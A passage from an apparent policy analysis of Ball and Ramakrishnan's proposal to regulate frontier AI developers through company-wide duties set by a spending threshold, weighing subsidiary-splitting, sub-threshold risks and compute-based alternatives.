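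Their stronger argument is that duties on the whole company can address risks that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's secret training method, or the company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately, for example if a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons works with a weaker model that has it.

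Such duties would also reduce arguments about when an updated model counts as new. The company could report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of its models instead of publishing a report for each release. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American financial regulation, which often applies to institutions because their products change quickly. Drug regulators can more easily approve one product at a time.

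A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending between subsidiaries. Two subsidiaries that spent $900 million each would both be under it, despite spending $1.8 billion together. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. This is a good answer to deliberate splitting, but it helps less with ordinary accounting choices, such as how much of a shared data centre's cost a search company should assign to AI research.

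The more serious problem is that dangerous models may come from companies below the threshold. At current rental prices, $1 billion would pay for about 70 training runs of 10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to risks from AI systems behind the frontier. They still think the leading companies would need special rules, because some risks would appear first at those companies.

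Transformer objected in 2024 that a model's cost tracks its performance less well than its compute does. That objection is weaker against a threshold for a company's total spending, which is meant to identify the leading developers, not to rank their models.

As an intermediate step, Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider company-wide duties for any developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. These duties would still not cover a leading developer that had never used that much compute in a training run.

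A spending threshold is still a fixed number, and Ball and Ramakrishnan chose it to identify the companies that build the most powerful systems. A broad reading of the illustrative clause could therefore forbid their proposal as a "similar measure". A legislature that preferred to regulate companies could replace the compute threshold in its existing law instead of passing a ban that would leave courts to decide which replacements were allowed.
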